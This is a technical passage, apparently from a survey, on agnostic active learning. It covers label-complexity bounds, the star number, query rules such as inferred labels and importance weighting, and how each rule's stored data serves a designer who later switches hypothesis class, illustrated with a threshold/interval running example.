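Kääriäinen (2006) established this lower bound in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*. Later work strengthened it to dν²/ε² for richer classes. The upper bound in the previous subsection exceeds it by a factor of θ times some logarithmic terms.

Kääriäinen also showed that misspecification can make active learning need as many labels as passive learning, even if every label is correct. Suppose H contains only "always yes" and "always no", and [0,1] is divided into billions of equal cells. The intended concept c gives all the inputs in a cell the same label, chosen by tossing a coin once for each cell. The same coin is used for every cell, and it lands on "yes" either 50.5% or 49.5% of the time, but the learner isn't told which. After the tosses c is fixed, so a labeller who knows c always answers correctly and gives the same answer if asked twice.

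One of the two hypotheses has an error of about 0.495 and the other about 0.505. With ε just under 0.01, the learner must identify the better one, which requires finding out which coin produced the labels. One cell's label gives information about another's only through the coin's bias, so querying any new cell is equivalent to one more toss, and querying the same cell again adds nothing. The learner needs about 27,000 labels for 95% confidence, and 100 times as many if ε is ten times smaller. A passive learner needs the same number. Any learner that must classify every input needs on the order of 1/ε² labels, though one that may abstain can sometimes avoid this requirement.

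The same construction works with thresholds. In the coin-flip example, we can replace the random answers between 0.2 and 0.4 with millions of tiny cells that each have a fixed label. The learner sees the same kind of data as before, and its disagreement region stops shrinking at the same point, even though every label is correct.

The learner can need far fewer labels when the errors are ordinary labelling mistakes. Suppose c is the threshold t = 0.3 and labellers give the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently at each request. The learner can run a binary search, request each label eleven times and take the majority answer. Seven steps, or 77 labels, narrow the threshold to a range of width 0.008, and the chance that any of the seven majorities is wrong is about 0.2%. The two-hypothesis example also has ν = 0.1 but needs about 1,200 labels.

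Kääriäinen's bound for misspecification applies to the worst case, in which the labels that no hypothesis can fit fall in the region on which the best hypotheses disagree. In the interval example, those labels fall outside that region.

### The star number

A designer may not know the input distribution well enough to calculate θ. Hanneke and Yang's *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) introduced the star number, which depends only on H. It is the largest s for which there are inputs x₁, …, x_s and hypotheses h₀, h₁, …, h_s in H such that, for each i ≥ 1, hᵢ differs from h₀ on xᵢ and on none of the other listed inputs.

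If the s inputs are equally likely and h* is h₀, then every hᵢ is at distance 1/s from h*. Together, the hᵢ cover all s inputs with their disagreements with h*, so θ is at least s. Hanneke and Yang proved that θ is at most s for every input distribution and every choice of h*, so the star number is the worst-case value of θ.

The star number of thresholds is 2. If h₀ switches labels between x₁ and x₂, moving the switch left past x₁ changes only the label of x₁, and moving it right past x₂ changes only the label of x₂. With a third input, at least two would lie on the same side of the switch, and moving the switch past the farther one would also change the label of the nearer one.

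For intervals it is infinite, because h₀ can be the empty interval and each hᵢ a tiny interval around one point. It is also infinite for straight lines in the plane, because if the inputs lie on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest. The √d result for linear separators therefore depends on the inputs being spread evenly over the sphere.

In the realizable case, *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* finds that active learning clearly improves on passive learning when the star number is much smaller than d/ε. If labellers err at a rate of up to β on any input, the condition is that the star number is much smaller than (1 − 2β)d/ε. For thresholds, the star number is 2, and (1 − 2β)d/ε is 80 when ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1.

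The star configuration is also used to prove lower bounds. If every answer so far matches h₀, the learner has no evidence about hᵢ until it asks about xᵢ. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) uses this to study a learner that must do well on k input distributions at once. It divides a star's inputs among the distributions, so θ under each is at most 1/k of the star number. The proof then considers pairs of inputs that the learner has not queried in its early requests, since an answer on either could change which hypothesis is best.

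### Decision trees and heavy-tailed inputs

Decision trees classify an input through a series of tests, each comparing one feature with a cut-off. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues give the first explicit bounds on θ for them. They show that θ is at most of order (ln n)^k if the data are n points on a regular grid, trees have at most k levels of tests, and no path through a tree tests the same feature twice. They also prove a lower bound that grows as (ln n)^(k−1), with constants that depend on k and the number of features.

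These bounds grow slowly with the amount of data but quickly with the depth of the tree. For a million points, (ln n)^k is about 14 for one level of tests, 190 for two and 2,600 for three. These figures leave out constants, but if θ were 2,600, the earlier comparison with passive learning would imply a saving in labels only for ν below about 0.0004.

Both assumptions are necessary. If a tree can test the same feature twice, it can pick out a thin slice of the grid between two thresholds. Trees that answer "yes" only on such a slice are all close to the rule "always no", but together the slices cover most of the data, so θ grows at least as fast as n^(1/m) for m features. Without the grid, θ can be even larger. Suppose the points lie on a diagonal, so that every feature of the i-th point equals i. A tree can then isolate that point by testing one feature to exclude all the points below it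 and another feature to exclude all the points above it. For every point, therefore, some tree differs from "always no" only at that point, and θ is at least n.

The same paper uses the link between ν and a stalled region to give a different kind of guarantee, that the algorithm returns a classifier with error at most (1 + ε)ν. With ε = 0.1 in the running example, it would accept any threshold with an error up to 0.11. To aim for an excess error of εν, an ordinary agnostic algorithm would first have to estimate ν, which takes many labels when ν is small. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues instead check when V stops shrinking quickly. By the steps above, a region can stall at a large mass only if ν is large enough to cause it, so a stall gives a lower bound on ν and therefore an acceptable level of excess error. If the region never stalls, the algorithm can keep narrowing V until the remaining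 classifiers agree on the whole dataset. The leading term in the number of labels is proportional to θ²/ε² and does not depend on ν.

The distribution of inputs can matter as much as the class. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, studies linear separators through the origin when one of them makes no errors, under a family of distributions ranging from log-concave ones, such as the Gaussian, to ones with increasingly heavy tails. In three or more dimensions, θ grows only like log(1/ε) if the tails are light enough. For an intermediate range of tails, the worst-case θ in n dimensions is of order ε^(−(n−2)/n), which at ε = 0.01 is about 5 in three dimensions and 40 in ten. For still heavier tails, the worst-case θ reaches 1/ε, and so does the number of labels if the learner must fix its supply of unlabelled inputs in advance.

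Sharma shows that a learner with unlimited unlabelled data can succeed with a number of labels that grows only logarithmically in 1/ε, for every distribution in the family. The algorithm works out the ideal direction to query, then searches the unlabelled pool for an input close enough to it. The pool size it needs depends on the distribution, and no size fixed in advance is enough for all of them. So a large θ may mean only that querying any disputed input is a poor way to choose what to label, not that the problem requires many labels.

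Price and Zhou take this idea further by comparing their learner with the best possible algorithm for the given H and input distribution, without using θ. If any algorithm can reach an error of order ν with m labels, theirs can do so with on the order of m log|H| labels, where |H| is the number of hypotheses in a finite class. They also show that reducing the log|H| factor is NP-hard in general. An error "of order ν" may be several times ν, so this guarantee is looser than ν + ε. That could be a serious loss in the running example, where ν is already 10%.

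### Removing θ from the leading term

Hanneke's 2025 algorithm keeps the stricter goal of ν + ε and removes θ from the leading term for every class. Its leading term is smaller than that of passive learning by a factor proportional to ν, which makes it of order

ν²(d + log(1/δ))/ε².

With ν = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this term is about 400, compared with 4,000 for the leading term of passive learning. It matches the lower bound of order dν²/ε², so for fixed δ it can be improved by at most a constant factor. Earlier general analyses had θ or a similar quantity in this term, so they guaranteed an improvement only for some classes and distributions.

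Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, describe the main idea of the 2025 algorithm as adaptively isolating regions of high variance while gradually pruning the class. Their own algorithm is passive but uses a similar strategy. It looks for two surviving hypotheses that have nearly the same error but disagree on many inputs. Determining which of the two is better takes many labels, because each matches about half of the labels on the inputs where they disagree. The algorithm moves all those inputs into a separate region Δ, and repeats this until no such pair is left outside Δ.

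This procedure can keep Δ small whatever the value of θ. Wherever the two hypotheses differ, exactly one is wrong, so if their errors are nearly equal, each is wrong on about half of the inputs that move into Δ. The lowest error achievable on the remaining inputs therefore falls by about half the mass moved. This error starts at ν and cannot go below zero, so Δ ends up with a mass of at most about 2ν. In the coin-flip example, the thresholds 0.2 and 0.4 are such a pair. Moving [0.2, 0.4) into Δ adds a mass of 0.2 to Δ and leaves no errors outside it.

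An active learner can then concentrate its queries in Δ, where a difference in overall error is magnified by a factor of about 1/(2ν). Comparing hypotheses there takes on the order of dν²/ε² labels. Outside Δ, hypotheses with nearly equal errors give nearly the same labels, so comparing them takes only on the order of d/ε labels, ignoring logarithmic factors.

A² has no such limit because it puts every input on which any two surviving hypotheses disagree into a single region. In the example with 100 dimensions, any two separators within 1% of h* differ on at most 2% of inputs, but A² would have to sample from a quarter of all inputs. Isolating one pair at a time restricts sampling to the inputs on which that pair differs.

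The result that active learning is always better applies to the leading term, and other terms can still depend on the class. If ν = 0, the leading term vanishes, but a learner still needs about 1/ε labels to rule out a rare interval, so the total must include a term that can be as large as 1/ε for some classes. The ν²/ε² term is larger than 1/ε only when ε is below ν², or below 0.01 for ν = 0.1. In a class like intervals, someone who wants only a rough classifier, or whose best hypothesis is almost perfect, may therefore get little of the saving that the leading term suggests.

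A learner can guarantee error at most ν + ε without returning a member of H. The passive algorithm of Hanneke and colleagues has two versions. The first uses a different hypothesis in each region, so the combined classifier may not belong to H. The second returns a single hypothesis from H that does nearly as well as the combined classifier in every region.

The second version works because it assumes the Tsybakov noise condition. This condition limits how often an input's two possible labels are almost equally likely, and it requires H to contain the Bayes classifier, the rule that gives each input its more probable label. That rule is best in every region, so at least one member of H always passes the test.

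The running example violates this assumption because the Bayes classifier is the interval itself. Suppose the regions were [0, 0.9) and [0.9, 1]. The best threshold is t = 0.3 in the first region and t = 1 in the second, where it predicts "no" almost everywhere. A patchwork of the two would match the intended concept almost everywhere, so its error would be zero, while every threshold in H has an error of at least 0.1.

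## Later query rules and the data they leave behind

A designer who learns that thresholds were the wrong class can switch to a richer one, such as intervals, and will want to reuse the labels already collected. How useful they are depends on the rule that chose which inputs to query. A rule that keeps a set of surviving hypotheses queries where hypotheses in one class disagree, so the sample is biased and cannot be freely reused with another class. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) lists this among the drawbacks of keeping such a set.

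A² leaves usable data if someone saves the labels it discards. In the running example, an interval learner could find the upper end of the interval from the first-round labels alone, because they include about 600 "no" answers above 0.9.

Later algorithms need fewer labels. According to *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023), almost all agnostic active learners for a single input distribution are still disagreement-based. Labels from the disagreement region are enough to choose a hypothesis within H, but they may not be enough to evaluate a classifier outside it. For example, if H consists of thresholds, an interval can differ from every surviving threshold at a point where the thresholds all agree, and the stored data may have no label there, or a wrong one.

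### Inferring a label by comparing best fits

Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni (2007), in *A general agnostic active learning algorithm*, replaced the slow disagreement check in A² with two runs of a supervised learner. Their algorithm keeps two sets of examples: T holds the labels that people gave, and S holds labels that the algorithm inferred. For each new input x it does the following:

1. Among the hypotheses that fit every label in S and label x "yes", find the one with the fewest mistakes on T.
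2. Do the same for the hypotheses that label x "no".
3. Compare the error rates of the two on S and T together. If one is worse by more than a margin Δ, or if one of the searches finds nothing, add x to S with the other hypothesis's label.
4. Otherwise ask a person, and add the answer to T.

After n inputs the margin is

Δ = β² + β(√e₁ + √e₂), with β² = (4/n) ln(8(n² + n)N²/δ),

where e₁ and e₂ are the two observed error rates and N is the largest number of ways in which H can label 2n inputs. For thresholds, N = 2n + 1. When both error rates are close to zero, Δ shrinks roughly as 1/n instead of 1/√n, and the label savings depend on this faster rate.

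The two hypotheses in step 3 both fit S, so the difference between their error rates is the same with the algorithm's inferred labels as with the true ones. A² relies on the same cancellation.

The proof that inferred labels match h* is by induction. Suppose h* fits S so far, and the best "yes" hypothesis at x is worse than the best "no" hypothesis by more than Δ. If h* labelled x "yes", it would make at least as many observed mistakes as the best "yes" hypothesis. The statistical bound would then imply that h* has a higher true error than the best "no" hypothesis, which contradicts the definition of h*. So with probability at least 1 − δ, h* fits every label in S, and the algorithm never needs many more labels than a passive learner. In a longer technical report, Dasgupta and colleagues add that the constrained search is easy for intervals and rectangles, but that minimising mistakes on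 T remains computationally hard for linear separators.

Dasgupta and colleagues call the labels in S "completely reliable", meaning that they agree with the best hypothesis, h*. The labels in T may conflict with h*.

### A "yes" that nobody gave

In the running example, let δ = 0.05 and suppose observed error rates equal true ones. At x = 0.95, the best threshold that predicts "yes" is t = 0.3, with an error of 0.1, and the best that predicts "no" is t = 1, with an error of 0.6. The difference of 0.5 exceeds Δ after about 1,150 inputs.

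Until then the algorithm queries every input, and the answer is "no" for each one in [0.9, 1]. After that, it stores every input in that range as a "yes" without querying it, although any labeller would have answered "no". After 10,000 inputs, S and T together contain about 115 queried "no" labels and 885 inferred "yes" labels from that range.

On these data, t = 0.3 makes 115 mistakes, so its error appears to be about 1.2% when it is actually 10%. Comparisons between surviving thresholds remain correct. For example, t = 0.31 makes about 100 more mistakes than t = 0.3, whether we count with the stored labels or the true ones.

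An interval learner that trains on S and T together chooses the wrong interval, because [0.3, 1] makes 115 mistakes on the stored data and the correct interval makes 885. Further inputs widen the gap. If the designer has recorded which labels came from people, the learner can train on T alone and use the early "no" answers to locate the upper end to within about 0.002. T is not a random sample, since after the first 1,150 inputs its labels are increasingly concentrated near 0.3. This does no harm here because one interval fits them all. With noisy labels, or a concept that no interval fits, mistakes near 0.3 would get too much weight.

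Dasgupta and colleagues tested the algorithm on streams of 10,000 inputs drawn uniformly from [0,1], repeating each experiment 20 times. With thresholds and randomly flipped labels, the number of queries was exponentially smaller than the number of inputs. When the noise was concentrated near the threshold, the reduction was only polynomial. With intervals, the algorithm queried every input at first, for a time roughly inversely proportional to the target's width, and then became more selective. In these tests the target was always in H and all the errors came from noise, so any inferred label that agreed with h* was correct, and the tests could not have included a case where both were wrong.

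### Weighting by the inverse of the query probability

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, took a different approach, which stores no inferred labels. For each input the learner chooses a probability p and queries the label with that probability. A label that it obtains counts 1/p times. After n inputs, the estimated error of a hypothesis h is

(1/n) × the sum of 1/p over the queried inputs that h gets wrong.

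If h gets an input wrong and the query probability p is 1/4, the learner queries the label with probability 1/4 and counts four mistakes, and otherwise counts none. The average is one mistake, the same as if it had always queried. This holds for any h that is wrong on the input, including hypotheses outside H, as long as p is above zero and the decision to query does not depend on the hidden label.

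For a larger example, suppose the learner sees 1,000 inputs and queries with probability p = 0.1 on [0.9, 1] and p = 1 elsewhere. About 100 inputs fall in [0.9, 1], and it queries about ten of them. Each "no" there counts ten times, so the estimated error is about 100/1,000, or 10%, for t = 0.3 and zero for the interval [0.3, 0.9). Both estimates are correct. Without weights, the estimated error of t = 0.3 would be about 10/910, or 1.1%.

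Small values of p save labels but increase the variance of the estimates. The standard error of the estimate for t = 0.3 is about three percentage points, compared with one point if the learner had queried everything.

The 2009 algorithm sets p to the spread of the losses the surviving hypotheses would incur on x. If hypotheses output only "yes" or "no" and each mistake has a loss of 1, the spread is 1 where any two survivors disagree and 0 where they all agree. All the weights are then 1, and the learner again queries only the disagreement region. With 1,001 evenly spaced thresholds, it drops t = 1 after about 1,000 inputs and never queries [0.9, 1] again. By 10,000 inputs, the estimated error of t = 0.3 has fallen to about 1%.

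Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that if p stays above some fixed positive value, error estimates converge to the true values for every hypothesis in H. For the loss-based choice of p, they prove only that the survivors' errors are close to that of h*. When hypotheses output scores rather than labels, this p can fall between 0 and 1. Suppose the surviving hypotheses' scores for the input x = 0.95 range from 0.8 to 0.9, and the loss is the distance between score and label. Then p is 0.1, and the learner would query one such input in ten even though every survivor predicts "yes".

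### Keeping the query probability above zero

The 2010 algorithm has no set of survivors. For each input x, it finds the hypothesis in H with the lowest weighted error so far, and then the best hypothesis that gives x the opposite label. Let G be the difference between their weighted errors. If G is small, the algorithm always queries. Otherwise, after k inputs, it queries with probability roughly proportional to

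(1/G² + 1/G) × (log k)/k.

This probability falls as the evidence against the opposite label grows, but it never reaches zero.

Beygelzimer and colleagues were partly responding to a weakness in earlier methods, where a single error, such as a computational shortcut that wrongly removes h* from the surviving set, can exclude it permanently. Their algorithm searches all of H every time, so h* remains available even after an error.

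At x = 0.95 in the running example, G is 0.5. With the constants from the experiments, and estimates equal to the true values, the learner queries every input in [0.9, 1] until it has seen about 350 inputs in all. The probability of querying an input in that interval then falls to 41% after 1,000 inputs, 5.5% after 10,000 and 0.7% after 100,000. By 10,000 inputs, people have given about 190 "no" answers in [0.9, 1], which are weighted to count as about 1,000.

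The next table shows what the different rules have stored about [0.9, 1] after 10,000 inputs.

| Query rule | "No" answers from people | Inferred "yes" labels | Estimated error of t = 0.3 | Best-fitting interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive learning | 1,000 | 0 | 10% | [0.3, 0.9) |
| Inferred labels (2007) | 115 | 885 | 1.2% | [0.3, 1] |
| Loss-based weights (2009), yes/no hypotheses | 100 | 0 | 1% | [0.3, 0.9) |
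| Weights without a surviving set (2010) | 190 | 0 | 10% | [0.3, 0.9) |

The 2009 rule leaves enough labels to find the right interval, but its estimate gives the designer little reason to look for one. With the 2010 data, the designer can see that thresholds are wrong on about a tenth of inputs and that an interval would correct those errors.

Beygelzimer and colleagues tested their algorithm with decision trees on two binary classification tasks. It did barely better than a passive learner with the same number of labels at distinguishing handwritten 3s from 5s. It did much better on network-intrusion records, where the two classes were easier to separate. On both tasks, the two learners had about the same test error after seeing the same number of inputs, as the theorem predicts.

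### Points where all of H agrees

The 2010 rule queries x = 0.95 only because H contains poor hypotheses, such as the threshold t = 1, that predict "no" there. Without them, the rule would have no opposite label to consider. Beygelzimer and colleagues assume from the start that at least two hypotheses in H disagree on every input. They say this keeps the focus on what distinguishes active from passive learning.

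A designer can easily violate that assumption. Suppose H contains only the thresholds from 0.2 to 0.4, as in the earlier example of a class narrowed by past experience. At x = 0.95 the second search finds nothing, so the 2010 formula gives no value for G. The natural convention is to treat G as infinite and set p to zero. The estimated error of t = 0.3 would then tend to zero, because no label from [0.9, 1] enters the sum. The intervals [0.3, 0.9) and [0.3, 1] would have the same estimated error, so a later interval learner could not choose between them.

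The 2007 algorithm does worse on this class. Step 3 infers a label whenever one of the searches fails, so the algorithm stores x = 0.95 as "yes" from the first input. After 10,000 inputs, it holds about 1,000 wrong labels from [0.9, 1] and no real ones.

A minimum query probability removes the problem for weighted methods. If p is at least 0.05 everywhere, then out of 10,000 inputs about 50 in [0.9, 1] get a real label, each with a weight of 20. The minimum adds about 400 labels in total outside [0.2, 0.4). These don't help to choose a threshold, but in effect they check the predictions on which all of H agrees. The general guarantee of Beygelzimer and colleagues covers this case but is very loose. It allows up to 2/p² times as many labels as supervised learning, which is 800 times as many when the minimum is 0.05.

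### Active Cover and its comparison across 22 datasets

Active Cover, the algorithm Huang and colleagues introduced in *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015), combines weighted queries with inferred labels. At the start of each epoch, it finds the classifiers that do nearly as well as the best on the stored data. Within their disagreement region, it queries with varying probability and weights the answers. Outside the region, it stores the current best classifier's prediction as if it were a label, with a weight of 1.

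Active Cover sets the query probabilities by solving an optimisation problem that keeps queries rare while limiting the variance of each classifier's estimated disadvantage. This helps when most disagreements are uninformative. In one constructed example, a label on almost any input counts against only a single classifier, and a few inputs split the class in half. Active Cover needs on the order of √n labels for n inputs in this example, while the 2010 rule queries nearly all n inputs. When ν = 0, the 2010 rule's label count grows with √n, whereas Active Cover's grows only logarithmically if θ is bounded.

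The stored predictions bias the sample, and Huang and colleagues use this bias in their proof. With high probability the predictions match those of h*, so the bias can only favor h* over its rivals, and the algorithm never drops h* by mistake. If the data is later used to train an interval learner, the same bias preserves the thresholds' shared mistake. Once the good thresholds agree on the label at x = 0.95, Active Cover records inputs there as "yes" at full weight.

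The paper also reported an early large comparison of agnostic active learners on 22 yes/no classification datasets, each with between a thousand and a million examples. All the algorithms trained models by online logistic regression. Huang and colleagues shuffled each dataset nine times, ran every algorithm on the first 80% and tested it on the rest. They used label budgets that doubled from 10 to 10,240 and scored each algorithm by the area under its curve of test error against the logarithm of the number of labels. The table gives the average reduction in that area relative to a passive learner with default settings.

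| Algorithm | Settings tuned for each dataset | One setting for all datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Online version of Active Cover | 16.1% | 7.2% |
| 2010 rule | 14.7% | 8.6% |
| 2010 rule, margin adjusted to observed error | 15.5% | 7.6% |
| 2010 rule with predicted labels | 15.9% | 9.5% |
| 2010 rule with predicted labels and adjusted margin | 15.5% | 8.1% |
| Passive learning | 9.5% | 7.2% |

Tuning mattered more than the choice of active learner. Practitioners can rarely tune for each dataset, because that requires labelled validation data. With the same setting for every dataset, Active Cover did no better than a tuned passive learner. Results also varied considerably with the order of the data.

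Where the 2010 rule would query with a small probability, the variants with predicted labels store the current classifier's prediction instead. With one setting for all datasets, this raised the improvement from 8.6% to 9.5% for one version of the rule and from 7.6% to 8.1% for the other. This was a modest practical reason to store predictions, at least for someone who intended to keep the same kind of model. The scores measure only the classifiers that the algorithms trained, not how a richer class would perform when trained on the stored data.

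### Querying only part of the disagreement region

The algorithm in *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2014) queries only part of the disagreement region. In each epoch, it builds a predictor that may abstain and requests labels only where the predictor does so. A linear program makes the predictor abstain as rarely as possible while ensuring that its predictions differ from those of each surviving hypothesis on at most a small fraction η of inputs.

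Suppose the surviving thresholds run from 0.2 to 0.4 and η is 0.01. The predictor can output "no" up to 0.21 and "yes" from 0.39, since no surviving threshold disagrees with it on more than 1% of inputs. The learner queries a region of mass 0.18 instead of 0.2. The reduction is much larger for classes whose members each differ from h* on few inputs, which vary from member to member. For linear separators with evenly spread or log-concave inputs, the method's label bounds match those of algorithms designed for those cases.

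Where all surviving hypotheses agree, the predictor can give their common label without using up any of η, so it never abstains there. Zhang and Chaudhuri guarantee that its rate of wrong answers is at most the error of h* plus η. In the running example, this bound permits every mistake on [0.9, 1].

Price and Zhou's learner, which competes with the best possible query strategy for a given class and input distribution, has the same limitation. Even the best strategy only has to find a good member of H, and labels from regions where all of H agrees don't help with that. Rules that choose within H more efficiently also leave fewer labels for testing H itself.

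### Regression-based methods and realizability

The algorithms described so far depend on finding the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes, which is computationally hard for many classes. Regression-based methods instead minimise a smooth loss, such as squared error, to fit a function f(x) that estimates the probability of a "yes". The classifier predicts "yes" where f(x) is above one half. Gradient methods can fit f for large models.

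Analyses of these methods usually assume that the function class contains the function giving the true probability of a "yes" at every input. This assumption is also called realizability, but it differs from ν = 0 because the labels can still be noisy. Zhu, for example, makes it when combining regression with deferral. In the running example, the assumption fails if the class consists of straight lines a + bx. The line that best fits the interval concept by squared error is about 0.24 + 0.72x, which crosses one half at x = 0.36. That threshold has an error of 0.16, although a different line would give t = 0.3 and an error of 0.1. More data do not help, because the line with the lowest squared error is not the line that classifies best.

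Active learning adds a second difficulty, which is that the best-fitting line changes when the learner restricts its queries to a smaller region. This doesn't happen if the class contains the true probability function, because that function is the best fit in every region.

Assuming that the class contains a correct hypothesis can also reduce the number of labels needed. *Practical, Provably-Correct Interactive Learning in the Realizable Setting* (2021) shows that any agnostic active classification algorithm is suboptimal in the worst case on some family of realizable problems. An algorithm that protects against misspecification can therefore need more labels than necessary when the assumption holds.

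In *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability*, Ganju and colleagues (2025) replace realizability with a weaker condition. For every region that the learner might query, the best function in the class for that region must classify inputs as the Bayes classifier does. Its probability estimates may be wrong, but where the true probability is far from one half, the estimate must also be some distance from one half. The class must also be convex, so the average of any two functions in the class is also in the class.

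For example, suppose the true probability of a "yes" is 0.1 below x = 0.3 and 0.9 above, and the class contains only non-decreasing functions with values between 0.3 and 0.7. The best fit is 0.3 below that point and 0.7 above it. Every estimate is off by 0.2, so realizability fails, but every classification is right and the new condition holds.

Their algorithm runs in epochs that double in length. In each epoch it fits a function to labels from the region still in question, then considers all functions in the class that are close to the fit on those inputs. Where these functions all give the same classification, it accepts that label and stops querying there. The final classifier gives each input the label from the first epoch in which the functions agreed on it, or from the last fit if they never did. Because it combines labels from different epochs, the final classifier may lie outside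 the class.

Under the Tsybakov noise condition with exponent β, the algorithm from Ganju and colleagues needs on the order of ε^(−(β+2)/(β+1)) inputs and ε^(−2/(β+1)) labels, ignoring other factors. For β = 1 and ε = 0.01, these expressions equal 1,000 and 100. The algorithm thus matches earlier methods' dependence on ε without requiring realizability.

The weaker condition allows wrong probabilities only if the resulting answers are right, so it still excludes the running example. Let the class be all non-decreasing functions from [0,1] to [0,1], which give thresholds when cut at one half. The best fit to the interval concept is 0 below 0.3 and 6/7 from there on, because six sevenths of the inputs above 0.3 are "yes" and the function cannot decrease. At x = 0.95 it estimates an 86% chance of "yes", but the true chance is zero.

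A piecewise classifier could in principle correct this, as the earlier patchwork of t = 0.3 and t = 1 did. But that patchwork needed a boundary at 0.9, and this algorithm places its boundaries where agreement ends. A non-decreasing function can predict "no" at 0.95 only if it stays at or below one half on all of [0.3, 0.95), which puts it far from the fit. With enough data, every function close to the fit predicts "yes" at 0.95, so the algorithm uses that label and stops querying there.

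## What near-optimality within the class says about the intended concept

Most of the agnostic learners described so far guarantee an error of at most ν + ε, and extra labels reduce only ε. In the running example, the final error is at most 0.11 when ε is 0.01 and at most 0.101 when ε is 0.001, but no number of labels will bring a threshold's error below 0.1. The designer set that floor by choosing thresholds instead of intervals.

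The bound does not give the value of ν. *Active Tolerant Testing* (Blum and Hu, 2017) shows that a learner can sometimes estimate ν without finding h*. For the class of rules that are positive on at most n intervals, its method estimates ν to within ε from about (1/ε⁶) log(1/ε) labels, however large n is. Finding a good rule takes on the order of n/ε² labels, so at ε = 0.1 the method needs fewer labels only if n is above roughly 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. An earlier method in *Active Property Testing* (2011) needs only about 1/ε⁴ labels, but it only distinguishes a class in which some rule fits perfectly from one in which every rule is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. Blum and Hu point out that it may reject the class with n = 100, even if that class would be good enough in practice, because describing the concept exactly takes 10,000 intervals.

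An estimate of ν would still not show where the errors are. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" on [0.3, 0.5) and on [0.6, 1], and "no" elsewhere. The best threshold is again t = 0.3 and ν is again 0.1, but the mistakes fall in [0.5, 0.6) instead of [0.9, 1]. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, want a guarantee that a safety-critical system makes no significant mistakes at all after a certain period. A bound on the average error, by contrast, allows any pattern of mistakes whose total probability is small enough, however serious the mistakes are.

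### The case for the benchmark

A learner that must return a member of H cannot do better than h*. The error that remains comes from the choice of H, and no query strategy can remove it.

The guarantee Balcan and colleagues proved also holds however the labels arise. A guarantee that requires a correct hypothesis in H doesn't apply when H has none, which may be the usual case. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises this problem for learners that ask a person when their hypotheses disagree. Realistically, the actual universe won't be in the hypothesis class, because the hypotheses have to be small enough for the learner to hold.

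When ν is small, the guarantee is strong even if the designer cares about more than the overall error rate. If an ordinary mistake has a loss of 1 and the worst possible mistake has a loss of C, the average loss is at most C(ν + ε). In any group that makes up a share m of the inputs, the error rate is at most (ν + ε)/m. For example, if ν and ε are both 0.001, the average loss is at most 0.02 when C = 10, and the error rate is at most 2% in a group that makes up a tenth of the inputs.

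In the running example, ν is 0.1. Even with ε close to zero, the same formulas allow an average cost as high as 1.0 and a group in which every answer is wrong. Both occur at the threshold t = 0.3.

### A different cost changes the best hypothesis

The error rate counts every mistake equally. Suppose instead that a mistake on [0.9, 1], where the dose is harmful, counts ten times as much as any other. The threshold t = 0.3 is wrong on all of that range and nowhere else, so its average loss is 10 × 0.1 = 1.0. The threshold t = 1, which in effect never predicts "yes", is wrong only on [0.3, 0.9), so its average loss is 0.6. No other threshold has a lower loss, so t = 1 is now the best hypothesis in the class. It becomes the best once a mistake on [0.9, 1] counts more than six times as much as any other.

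A learner scored on plain error still returns t = 0.3. Reducing ε only brings the learner closer to the best hypothesis under the wrong measure. Two designers with the same inputs, labels and hypothesis class can therefore have different best hypotheses. Designers who know the costs in advance can build them into the loss the learner minimises.

Omniprediction postpones that choice. An omnipredictor, as *Omnipredictors* (2021) defines it, gives each input a number f(x) between 0 and 1. For every loss in a chosen family, some function of f(x) must do almost as well as the hypothesis in the class that is best for that loss. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) points out that a decision-maker can then learn one model and choose the loss afterwards without retraining.

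In the running example, let f be the best non-decreasing fit described earlier, which is 0 below 0.3 and 6/7 from there on. Suppose a wrong "yes" is w times as bad as a wrong "no". Answering "yes" has the lower expected loss when f(x) is above w/(w + 1). For w = 1 this cut-off is 0.5, which gives the threshold t = 0.3. For w = 10 it is about 0.91, above 6/7, so the answer is "no" everywhere. The same f gives the best threshold for every value of w.

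But f is compared only with thresholds. It assigns the same 86% to x = 0.5 and x = 0.95, so no cut-off on its output can recover the interval. The definition also covers only losses that depend on the label and the answer, so it isn't enough for a designer who wants the loss to depend on the input as well, for instance because some patients are frailer than others.

Requiring multicalibration, which is one route to omniprediction, would expose the mistake. According to *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, earlier work showed that a multicalibrated predictor minimises every convex loss. Such a predictor's probabilities must match the true frequencies within each of many groups, not just overall. If the groups are the sets that thresholds label "yes", one of them is [0.9, 1]. There f predicts 86% but the true frequency is zero, so f is not multicalibrated. A multicalibrated predictor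 would have to predict values near zero in that range, and a learner could discover this only from labels collected there.

### Groups that an average can hide

An average error of 10% may mean a 10% error in every group, or a 100% error in a group that makes up a tenth of the population and none elsewhere. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* gives the example of cancer detection, where models with good overall accuracy often miss rare subtypes. Its learner works with k input distributions, one for each group, and evaluates a hypothesis by its worst-group error, the highest error it has in any group. If ν now stands for the lowest worst-group error in H, the learner returns a hypothesis whose worst-group error is at most ν + ε.

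Labels from the disagreement region are no longer enough for this. Errors that all surviving hypotheses share still cancel within each group, as in A², but the learner also has to know which group has the highest error.

*Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* gives an example with two hypotheses and two groups, shown here with illustrative numbers. In group 1, h₁ is never wrong and h₂ is wrong on 10% of inputs. In group 2, they disagree on 5% of inputs, where h₂ is always right, and both are wrong on a further share s. The worst-group error is 5% + s for h₁ and 10% for h₂, so h₁ is better if s is 4% and h₂ is better if s is 6%. The labels in the disagreement region are the same in both cases, so the learner must also query labels for inputs on which the two hypotheses agree.

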